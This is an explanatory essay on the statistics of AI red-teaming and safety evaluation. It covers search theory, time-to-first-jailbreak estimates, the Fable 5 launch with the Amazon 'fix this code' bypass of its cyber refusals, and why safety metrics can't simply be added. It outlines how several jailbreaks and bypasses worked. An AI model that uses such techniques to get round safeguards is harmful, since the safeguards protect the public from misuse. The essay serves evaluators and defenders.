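More effort usually raises d by less and less. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how this happens for the US Navy during the Second World War, when it was hunting submarines. In his model of a random search, c is the area that the searchers have swept, counting repeats, divided by the area where the target could be. The chance of finding the target is then:

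d = 1 − e⁻ᶜ

Sweeping an area equal to the whole search zone along a random path gives a detection probability of 63%, because the path covers some parts twice and misses others. A second sweep of the same size raises the probability to 86% and a third raises it to 95%, so the same amount of work adds 63 percentage points at first, then 23, then 9.

Red teamers are worse off than Koopman's pilots, because they don't know how large the search area is and their methods may not reach all of it. Suppose there's a 30% chance that a jailbreak is a kind the team would never try. Then d can't rise above 0.7 however long the team works, and a 90% prior that a jailbreak exists can't fall below 73%. At that point, a different method may be more useful than thousands more hours with the same ones. An automated technique reported by the UK AI Security Institute later broke defences that had survived thousands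 of hours of human testing, generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Software testers have tried to measure diminishing returns directly in fuzzing, where a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to another program to try to make it crash. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asked what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. He borrowed his answer from ecology. A biologist who keeps catching species she has already recorded has probably seen most of the species her traps can catch.

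*STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing with the Good–Turing estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next test will discover something new:

chance of a new type on the next test ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

In an invented example, red teamers run 500 sessions and record several types of failure, six of which appear only once, each in a different session. The chance that the next session will show a new type is about 6/500, or 1.2%. The estimate uses the types seen once because, if the 500 sessions were shuffled, the last one would show a type absent from the other 499 only if it were one of those six sessions. At that rate, the team should expect at most about six new types in its next 500 sessions, since the chance falls as it finds more of them.

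The method can still work when a search finds no bugs. In fuzzing, the "species" are the different paths that inputs take through a program, and a fuzzer discovers many paths even if none leads to a crash. A red team that has found no complete jailbreak would also need something else to count, such as the different ways it got past one layer of the safeguards. If it counts only complete jailbreaks, the formula gives 0% even after three sessions, which are too few to support that conclusion.

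A tiny chance per test can also matter when tests run quickly. About 100 hours into one fuzzing campaign in *STADS*, the chance that an input would find a new path was about 2 in 100 million, according to a simple estimate that the paper describes as unreliable. At an assumed 1,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer would still find a new path about every 14 hours.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) reaches the much more sceptical conclusion that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, this provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting how many fish they catch both times. According to the paper, this method fails for software flaws because it's often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the samples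 aren't independent.

Both objections apply to jailbreaks. If another analyst counts the six types seen once as three types seen twice, the Good–Turing estimate drops from 1.2% to zero without any change in the evidence. The estimate also assumes the next session will be like the earlier ones. It can help a team decide whether to continue with the same method, but it can't predict what a new team with a different method would find. The sceptical paper seems right on that second question.

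### Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its launch post said that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, those hours came from the public competition, in which people attacked the older Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained the probe separately for Opus 4.8 and acknowledged that the two systems were not identical. CyberScoop missed this distinction and reported that Fable 5 itself had gone through 1,000 hours of testing.

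The other searches before launch varied a great deal in length and results.

| Searcher | Effort | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt one strategy, and about five more on another technique | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
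| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | Similar safeguards | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards |

Testers had found narrow jailbreaks before the release, and the null result concerned only universal ones. Anthropic chose tasks that its models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure was more likely to come from the safeguards than from a lack of ability.

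Almost immediately, someone known online as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts, and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had got around the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse.

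On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also gives a larger total for the red teaming, "thousands of hours", which includes work by Anthropic's own staff as well as outside testers.

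The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and described its method in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it repaired the code when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

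The bypass unlocked only one kind of behaviour, so it didn't contradict the claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It also didn't contradict Anthropic's statement at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible. Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's rerun of the Amazon tests is right, the bypass didn't contradict that conclusion either. Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

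Two other claims held up less well. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from "making any progress" on a set of cyber tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, and the Amazon report showed that the result didn't extend to people who reworded their requests. Anthropic had also called jailbreaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult". The bypass took three ordinary words and some manual work, so the claim holds only if "jailbreak" excludes minor bypasses like this one.

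Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique got through only requests in the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that company officials told the administration the technique was relatively simple and revealed no flaw in the safety systems. Moussouris went further and said it was not a bypass at all, because defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

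CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5's cybersecurity capabilities alarmed the government. It had some reason for concern, because the underlying model was very good at writing exploits, the technique got past a refusal with hardly any effort, and it wasn't obvious in the first days how much further the technique could go. A three-week shutdown of both models is harder to justify if much weaker models could do the same things. But most of the public evidence that they could comes from Anthropic, and Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report, got it from Anthropic.

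The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and the extra false alarms partly support her prediction. Anthropic also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

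The long search before launch probably missed the "fix this code" technique because participants were looking for something else. Anthropic's tasks involved exploiting flaws, building ransomware and worms, and breaking into systems, so a participant who got the model to repair a file would have had nothing to submit. Participants may have had almost no chance of detecting that kind of bypass, even if they had a much better chance of detecting a universal jailbreak. The 1,000 hours were therefore never good evidence that narrow bypasses were out of reach. For the same reason, the bypass is only weak evidence that a universal jailbreak was within reach.

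### Capability verdicts as empty searches

A verdict that a model is below a capability threshold also rests on a search, in which testers tried to elicit a dangerous ability and saw too little of it to meet the threshold. Here d is the chance that they would have seen the ability if the model had it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts with a 30% probability that its new model is above a threshold, and its tests then find no sign that it is. If the tests had a 60% chance of detecting a model above the threshold, the probability falls to about 15%. If they had a 90% chance, it falls to about 4%. The company would publish "below the threshold" in both cases, although it is more than three times as likely to be wrong in the first.

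Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser protections, in the lower of two cyber risk tiers, partly because of this kind of evidence. A model in the upper tier can carry out entire cyber operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a simple company network in six of ten attempts. It got as far as step 21 of 23 on a similar network with basic defences, and made only limited progress on a simulated industrial control system.

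The networks in these tests were small, nobody was defending them, and the model didn't have to choose its own target, so a model that can't finish them would probably struggle against a well-defended company. But the institute thought the model would probably do better with a higher limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and drew "no strong conclusion" about its ability to attack industrial systems by itself. Small numbers of attempts add to the uncertainty. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

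Refusals can also lower d, and even with a helpful-only version, testers still have to find the right tools, instructions and token limit. A later team that finds better ones could find that the same model, with unchanged weights, is above the threshold.

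## Time to the first jailbreak as a measured result

A red team's hours can measure either effort spent, which is how long the team searched and usually depends on its budget, or effort required, which is how long it took to find something. If a team with a 40-hour contract finds a universal jailbreak after 7 hours and keeps looking for more, the effort spent is 40 hours and the effort required, or time to first jailbreak, is 7 hours.

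Time to first jailbreak is an outcome, namely how long a stated team took to find a stated kind of jailbreak in a stated system. Unlike effort spent, it bears directly on safety, because an attacker who needs a month is more likely to give up or get caught than one who needs ten minutes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expects to rule out universal jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. Time to first jailbreak measures progress towards that aim.

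### Ten minutes and seven hours

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models, Model A and Model B, released six months apart. On each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on Model A and over seven hours on Model B, a difference the institute describes as roughly 40-fold. The resulting attacks had success rates of 98% on Model A and 89% on Model B. The caption to these results refers to "an expert red-teamer" and mentions no repeat of either search.

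The two times cover different work. On Model A, the tester found and used an already public vulnerability, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. Model B required a new and complex attack. If Model A's developer had blocked that public attack before the test, the tester might have needed another ten minutes or several hours.

The choice of request can affect the time to a jailbreak almost as much as the choice of model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took his team at the institute about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes this roughly 30-fold difference to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of dangerous requests. The difference helps explain why a new model can look very robust in its system card while people on social media quickly post harmful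 answers from it. Davies uses time as a measure but calls it "a pretty rough metric".

The table lists the institute's other published times, including two from OpenAI's 2026 system cards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

| System | Kind of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model B, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
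| Two recent models from different companies | Biological misuse | 30 minutes and 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological and other misuse | 5 hours and 10 minutes |
| An open-weight model | Unspecified | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber misuse | Often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the system before those changes. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This is probably the same jailbreak, so counting both reports would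 probably count one result twice.

### How much one search can show

A single time is a very noisy estimate. Suppose a tester who hasn't yet succeeded is equally likely to succeed in every hour of the search. If the mean time is m hours, then:

chance of needing more than t hours = e^(−t/m)

This makes short and long searches common even when the mean stays the same. If Model B's mean were 277 hours, 2.5% of searches would succeed within seven hours, and if it were 1.9 hours, 2.5% would last longer than seven hours. So a single seven-hour search is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mean anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. For Model A, the same calculation gives just under 3 minutes to about 6.6 hours.

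The ratio between the models is even less certain. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, the chance that the search on the second takes at least r times as long as the search on the first is 1/(1 + r). For a ratio of 42, that chance is 1 in 43, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For a ratio of 39, it is exactly 2.5%, so the 95% range for the true ratio runs from 42 ÷ 39 to 42 × 39. Model B could therefore be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600 times as hard to jailbreak as Model A.

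More testers would narrow these ranges quickly. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which several people searched each model separately and their average times were still ten minutes and seven hours.

| Testers per model | Range for Model B's mean time | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 277 hours | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 5 | 3.4 to 22 hours | 11 to 156 |
| 10 | 4.1 to 15 hours | 17 to 103 |
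| 20 | 4.7 to 11 hours | 22 to 79 |

Each search would need a different tester, working independently, because someone who already knows a jailbreak can't search for it from scratch.

Twenty measured times would also show whether the constant rate is a reasonable assumption. Testers probably learn about a system as they go. If the chance of success per hour grew in proportion to the time already spent, seven hours would be compatible with a mean of about 3 to 39 hours, and the ratio could be from about 7 to 260. If testers instead ran out of ideas, the ranges would be wider than under a constant rate.

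A public attack was enough to jailbreak Model A, while an expert had to invent one for Model B. This difference doesn't depend on the time taken and also suggests that Model B was harder to jailbreak, so that conclusion is fairly safe. However, the figure of 40 could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The institute also warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured, so this pair may not be typical.

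### Searches that stop too early

Some searches end before anyone finds a jailbreak. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the researcher knows only that a jailbreak would take longer than the search did. If a team searches for 74 hours, as long as Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, and stops without a universal jailbreak, its time to the first universal jailbreak is "more than 74 hours".

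If the success rate is constant, the rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. This team searched for 74 hours without success, so its mean time to success exceeds 74 ÷ 3, or about 25 hours, with 95% confidence. The search gives no upper limit, since there may be no such jailbreak to find. A success in hour 74 would have given an upper limit as well as the same lower limit.

An attacker can find a jailbreak in less time than the lower limit on the mean. With a mean of 25 hours, about a third of searches would succeed within the first ten hours.

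Censored searches also make averages misleading. In an invented example, five teams each search a system for up to 40 hours. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and two stop at 40 hours without a jailbreak. The successful teams average 15.7 hours, but this ignores the teams that found the system hardest. Counting the other two as 40 gives 25.4 hours, which is still too low because they hadn't finished. If the rate of success is constant over time, the right estimate is the total search time divided by the number of successes, or 127 ÷ 3, about 42 hours. The median is a good alternative because it doesn't require assuming a constant rate. Three of the five teams had succeeded by hour 30, so the median is 30 hours however long the other two would have taken.

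*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, handles censoring in a similar way but measures effort in dollars. The researchers combined 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them on four models. They estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the remaining attacks on about 100 requests. An attack counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemistry.

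For Grok 4.5, the estimated cost was between $102 and $206 in four of the five fields, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, between $307 and $581. The team found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model, and none in any field on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists all these costs as "more than $14,200", a limit based on the rule of three. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the spread between models as "over a hundredfold". This ratio is only a lower limit because it includes a censored cost.

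Timm and colleagues' formula estimates an average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed with the first attack on the list. They therefore go too far in interpreting the limit as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. The limit also applies only to their method, which left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. The UK AI Security Institute's experts, by contrast, developed new attacks and often jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The versions tested also differed, because OpenAI worked to block the institute's specific jailbreaks before launch.

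### Experience, access and sharing

Testers get better with practice. OpenAI prefers red teams that have worked on many of its launches because they build up knowledge of its safeguards. The hours they report on a new model therefore leave out most of the time they spent learning to attack earlier ones. The reported time is a fair guide to how long an attacker with similar experience would need, but a poor guide for a beginner. The UK AI Security Institute expected a novice to need far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the one on Model B.

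Testers' practice also makes it hard to track how safeguards improve over the years. If safeguards become twice as hard to break and testers become twice as fast, the time to the first jailbreak stays the same. Davies says his team has responded to every improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks. The seven hours for biological misuse in 2025 and the six hours for cyber misuse in 2026 therefore wouldn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, even if the requests had been the same. A fairer comparison would have similar testers attack the old and new models in the same month, with the same tools.

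Measuring the time to the first jailbreak in expert hours leaves out the work a program does. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. A time reported for such an attack could leave out the computing power and the weeks someone might have spent writing the algorithm. It would also be ambiguous, because four people working for an hour have spent one hour by the clock and four hours of labour.

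Dividing one model's time by another's doesn't remove the effect of the attacker's skill. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of randomly assembled attacks were universal in at least one field on Grok 4.5 and 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 3.5. Among attacks chosen by an experienced red-teamer, the shares were 77% and 46%, a ratio of 1.7. A 40-fold difference in time for one expert could likewise be much larger or smaller for another attacker.

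Privileged access usually shortens the time to the first jailbreak. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would have none of this and might have accounts suspended, so "within hours" probably underestimates the time they would need.

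But the public also includes many more attackers than a red team. If 100 people search independently, each succeeding at a constant rate with a mean time of 277 hours, the first success comes after 2.8 hours on average. To estimate when the first success will come, a developer would need to know roughly how many people are trying.

Sharing a jailbreak further reduces the effort per user. If one person spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and 10,000 people use it (invented numbers), the search takes 36 seconds per user. Model A's ten minutes is the time an attacker needs once somebody else has done the work. How long a high time to first jailbreak protects the public therefore depends on how soon the finder shares the jailbreak and how quickly the developer notices and blocks it.

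Blocking a jailbreak changes the system, so the measured time no longer describes the current version. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 Sol initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after new safeguards were added. The institute still expected more red teaming to find jailbreaks similar to its own. If a developer keeps repairing a model, the time to the next jailbreak after each repair would be more informative than the time to the first. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that took 20 minutes to find will keep working on them.

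## Why the four cannot be added or ranked against each other

A capability level, a violation rate, a jailbreak success rate and a number of red-team hours can be added as numbers, but the total may not describe anything. Measurement theory studies when sums, differences and ratios of numbers correspond to facts about the things measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* gives an example where a ratio doesn't. An object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

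In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and couldn't agree. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several forms. He distinguished them by how a scale's numbers can change without losing information, and called such changes permissible. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his classification to AI and gives a model's type of architecture as an example of a nominal scale.

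| Scale | Permissible changes | Everyday example | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swap any label for any other unused one | Numbers on football shirts | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Capability level |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Release date |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Red-team hours |
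| Absolute | None | Number of eggs in a box | Violation rate, jailbreak success rate |

The absolute scale, which is used for counts and probabilities, is a later refinement. The four results in a system card therefore belong to three types of scale.

### A conclusion has to survive relabelling

Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if permissible changes of scale never affect whether it is true. If a statement involves several scales, this must hold when each scale is changed independently of the others. "80 degrees is twice 40 degrees" is not meaningful, because it is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius, where the same temperatures are about 26.7 and 4.4. A meaningful statement can still be false, such as "I weigh 1,000 times what I did last year", which is false in both pounds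 and kilograms.

The claim that model A is safer than model B because A's total is lower must stay true under every permissible change to every term in the total. Otherwise it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the numbers down.

Addition should also correspond to something in the world. In the theory that Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in 1971, a scale maps relations among objects onto relations among numbers. Laying two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, so lengths can be added. Red-team hours can be added too, since 40 hours of searching followed by another 34 make 74 hours. But two models at level 2 don't make a model at level 4, so capability levels can't be added.

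### Any numbers in the right order will do for capability levels

Suppose a company has four capability levels, with 4 the most dangerous. Model A is at level 4 and has a violation rate of 1%. Model B is at level 3 and has a violation rate of 3%. An analyst adds each model's level to its violation rate in percentage points and treats the lower total as the safer one. (The models and their numbers are invented.)

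| Model | Level | Violation rate | Total with levels coded 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total with levels coded 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1% | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3% | 6 | 7 |

A looks safer under the first coding, and B looks safer under the second. Both codings put the levels in the right order, so neither is more correct. A has the lower total when the codes for levels 3 and 4 are less than two apart, and B does when they are more than two apart. An ordinal scale has no fixed distance between its levels, so no fact about the models determines which coding to use.

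The ranking also depends on how the analyst writes the violation rates. If she keeps the first coding but enters the rates as 0.01 and 0.03 instead of 1 and 3, the totals become 4.01 and 3.03, and B looks safer again.

Averaging levels causes the same problem. Even a median, which depends only on the order of the scores, needs them all to be on one scale. OpenAI's "High" describes one ability in biology and another in cybersecurity, so taking the median of a model's levels across areas would mean assuming that "High" is equally high in each.

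### Hours and percentages have different units

Red-team hours are on a ratio scale, so changing them to minutes is permissible. That alone is enough to upset a total that includes them. Say an analyst gives a model one point for every hour of red teaming and takes away one point for every percentage point of its violation rate. Model C had 20 hours of red teaming and has a violation rate of 2%, so it scores 18. Model D had 22 hours and has a violation rate of 6%, so it scores 16. If the analyst records the time in minutes instead, C scores 1,198 and D scores 1,314, which puts D ahead. (These numbers are invented too.)

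Quantities in different units can still be divided by one another. Physicists divide mass by volume to get density, and a red team can divide the number of jailbreaks it found by the hours it spent. The resulting figure passes the relabelling test, because switching from hours to minutes divides every model's figure by 60 and leaves the models' order unchanged. It may still be a poor guide to which model is safer, for example if the teams differ in skill.

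### Percentages of different things

Violation rates and jailbreak success rates cannot be meaningfully added, even though both are proportions. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a violation rate of 5.33% on plain harmful prompts, and Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on 1% of its queries. The sum, 6.33%, is not the failure rate for any set of cases, because the prompts and the queries were different, and the safeguards were off in one test and on in the other.

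Pooling the two sets would average their failure rates. The same applies to OpenAI's workplace test, where the category rates added up to far more than the overall rate. A test with equal numbers of Anthropic's prompts and Gray Swan's queries, each run as before, would have a failure rate of about 3.2%. A different mixture could give any rate between 1% and 5.33%.

A shared denominator isn't always enough either. The chance that at least one of two things happens is:

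P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Two rates can be added only if the two events can't both happen. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful goals, a plain request achieves 30 and a jailbreak achieves 50. If the jailbreak works on every goal that the plain request achieves, someone who tries both methods achieves 50 goals. If it works on none of them, that person achieves 80. The number could be anywhere in between, and readers can't work it out unless the testers publish the overlap. If the figures were 60 and 70, adding them would give 130 goals out of 100.

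### More effort can be good news or bad news

An analyst who adds up a score has to decide whether each term should raise or lower it. This is easy for violation rates and jailbreak success rates, since lower is safer. But more red-team effort doesn't clearly indicate a safer or a less safe model. A high number of hours may mean that the model was hard to break, or that the developer ordered more tests because it was unusually worried about the model or had more money. The 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI spent on one part of its search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra probably reflect its concern and its budget at least as much as the strength of the safeguards.

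For the same result, more red-team effort is a better sign. Three jailbreaks in 1,000 hours are better news than three in ten hours, if the teams and targets are alike. But the value of an extra hour depends on the result. If a team has found no jailbreaks, another 500 hours without one are further evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find. The same 500 hours add little reassurance if the team has already found a universal jailbreak that anyone could copy. No fixed number of points per hour fits both cases, so the hours should be reported with the result they help to interpret.

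### A higher rate isn't necessarily a bigger problem

Comparing the numbers is also not enough to rank the results against each other. Suppose a company's violation rate is 2% on plain harmful requests, and attackers who get 100 attempts per goal achieve 40% of their goals. The company might write, "Our jailbreak success rate is higher than our violation rate, so jailbreaks are the bigger problem." Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements, which summarise what happened in a test, from evaluative claims, which judge one thing better or worse than another. The statement that the jailbreak rate is higher is descriptive and plainly true, but the conclusion that jailbreaks are the bigger problem is evaluative and needs more evidence.

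The missing evidence is how often each situation comes up and how much damage each failure does. For either kind of failure:

expected harm = number of occasions × failure rate × average harm per failure

In this invented case, the company gets 10,000 plain harmful requests a month, and ten attackers each spend 100 attempts on one goal. The plain requests lead to 200 violations (2%), and the attackers achieve four of their ten goals on average (40%). If all these failures were equally harmful, the plain requests would do 50 times as much harm as the jailbreaks. With 1,000 attackers, there would be 400 successful jailbreaks, which would do twice as much harm as the plain requests. Even ten attackers could do more harm than everyone else if they got working exploits while the plain requests produced bad diet advice. The two percentages would be the same in all three situations.

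The number of attempts testers allow can also reverse the ranking. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the jailbreak success rate is below the 2% violation rate with one attempt but rises to about 4.9% with ten.

A capability level can't be ranked against a rate. Asking whether "Critical" is worse than a 5% violation rate is like asking whether a hardness of 7 is more than 3 kilograms.

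### Putting everything on a common scale first

Analysts often deal with mismatched units by normalising. For each measure, they give the best model in the comparison a 0 and the worst a 1, place the others proportionally in between, and add up the results. This removes the units, but it also sets how much of one measure counts as equal to a given amount of another, usually without anyone choosing that ratio.

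The table shows five invented models. The analyst starts with P, Q, R and S, weights the two measures equally, and later adds model T. A lower score means a safer model.

| Model | Violation rate | Jailbreak success rate | Score before T joins | Score after T joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Q | 3% | 20% | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| R | 5% | 10% | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| S | 4% | 90% | 1.750 | 1.150 |
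| T | 21% | 60% | – | 1.625 |

At first the violation rates run from 1% to 5% and the jailbreak success rates from 10% to 90%, so one percentage point of violation rate counts against a model as much as 20 points of jailbreak success rate. Adding model T extends the range of violation rates to 21%, and one point then counts only as much as four. This reverses the order of P, Q and R, although nobody retested them. A developer that wanted R to come first could have achieved this by adding a model with a very high violation rate to the comparison.

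The analyst could avoid this by fixing the ranges in advance, for example by scoring every rate on a scale from 0% to 100%. One point of violation rate would then always count as much as one point of jailbreak success rate, but the analyst would still have to justify treating them as equal.

Ranking the models on each measure and averaging the ranks doesn't help much, because adding another model can change the order of the others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 school and university subjects and records several measures for each, such as accuracy and speed. For high school world history, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by accuracy, time taken and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came out ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate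 than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found the same kind of reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Another option is to rank one model above another if it does better on most of the measures. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The ranking forms a circle, so none of the three models is best. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three measures and found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

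These failures are examples of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It applies when at least two voters, here the measures, rank at least three options, here the models. If a rule always combines the voters' rankings into one consistent overall ranking, whatever those rankings are, puts one option above another whenever all the voters do, and orders any two options only by how the voters rank those two, then it must make one voter a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Averaging ranks breaks the last condition, which is why Llama 2 could change the order of two other models.

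Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than this may suggest. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real measures often follow a pattern. For instance, there may be a way to order the models along a line so that each measure has a single peak and scores fall the further a model is from it in either direction. Majority voting, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most measures, then gives a consistent ranking. The researchers tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the pattern held for all 57 subjects. Someone with several safety measures could run the same check. But majority voting counts a difference of 0.1 points as much as a difference of 50, and it can't include red-team effort without a decision about whether more effort is better or worse.

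More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem either. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a disagreement about the resulting scores. Some researchers treat equal differences in score as equal differences in ability. Others reply that stretching the scale in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. If they are right, adding such a score to a violation rate has the same problem as adding a capability level to one.

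### Decisions that seem to need one number

There is a reasonable argument for combining the results with a formula. A company has to make a single decision about whether to release a model, and that decision in effect weighs the results against each other, so the company might as well do the weighing openly. Decision analysts have long built such formulas. One study for the US Air Force scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes and added up the scores.

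Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, describe the central question as how much of one objective a decision-maker would give up for a fixed improvement in another. If the answers fit together in the right way, they justify an additive value function:

value = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the result on the first measure, and v₁ converts it into points. The points come from trade-offs the decision-maker has stated, so they aren't arbitrary codes. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) states that, for three or more measures, an additive value function exists if and only if the measures are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that preferences over any group of measures never depend on the levels of the others.

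Everyday preferences often break this condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. For these diners, it makes no sense to give red wine a fixed number of points and add them to the points for the main course.

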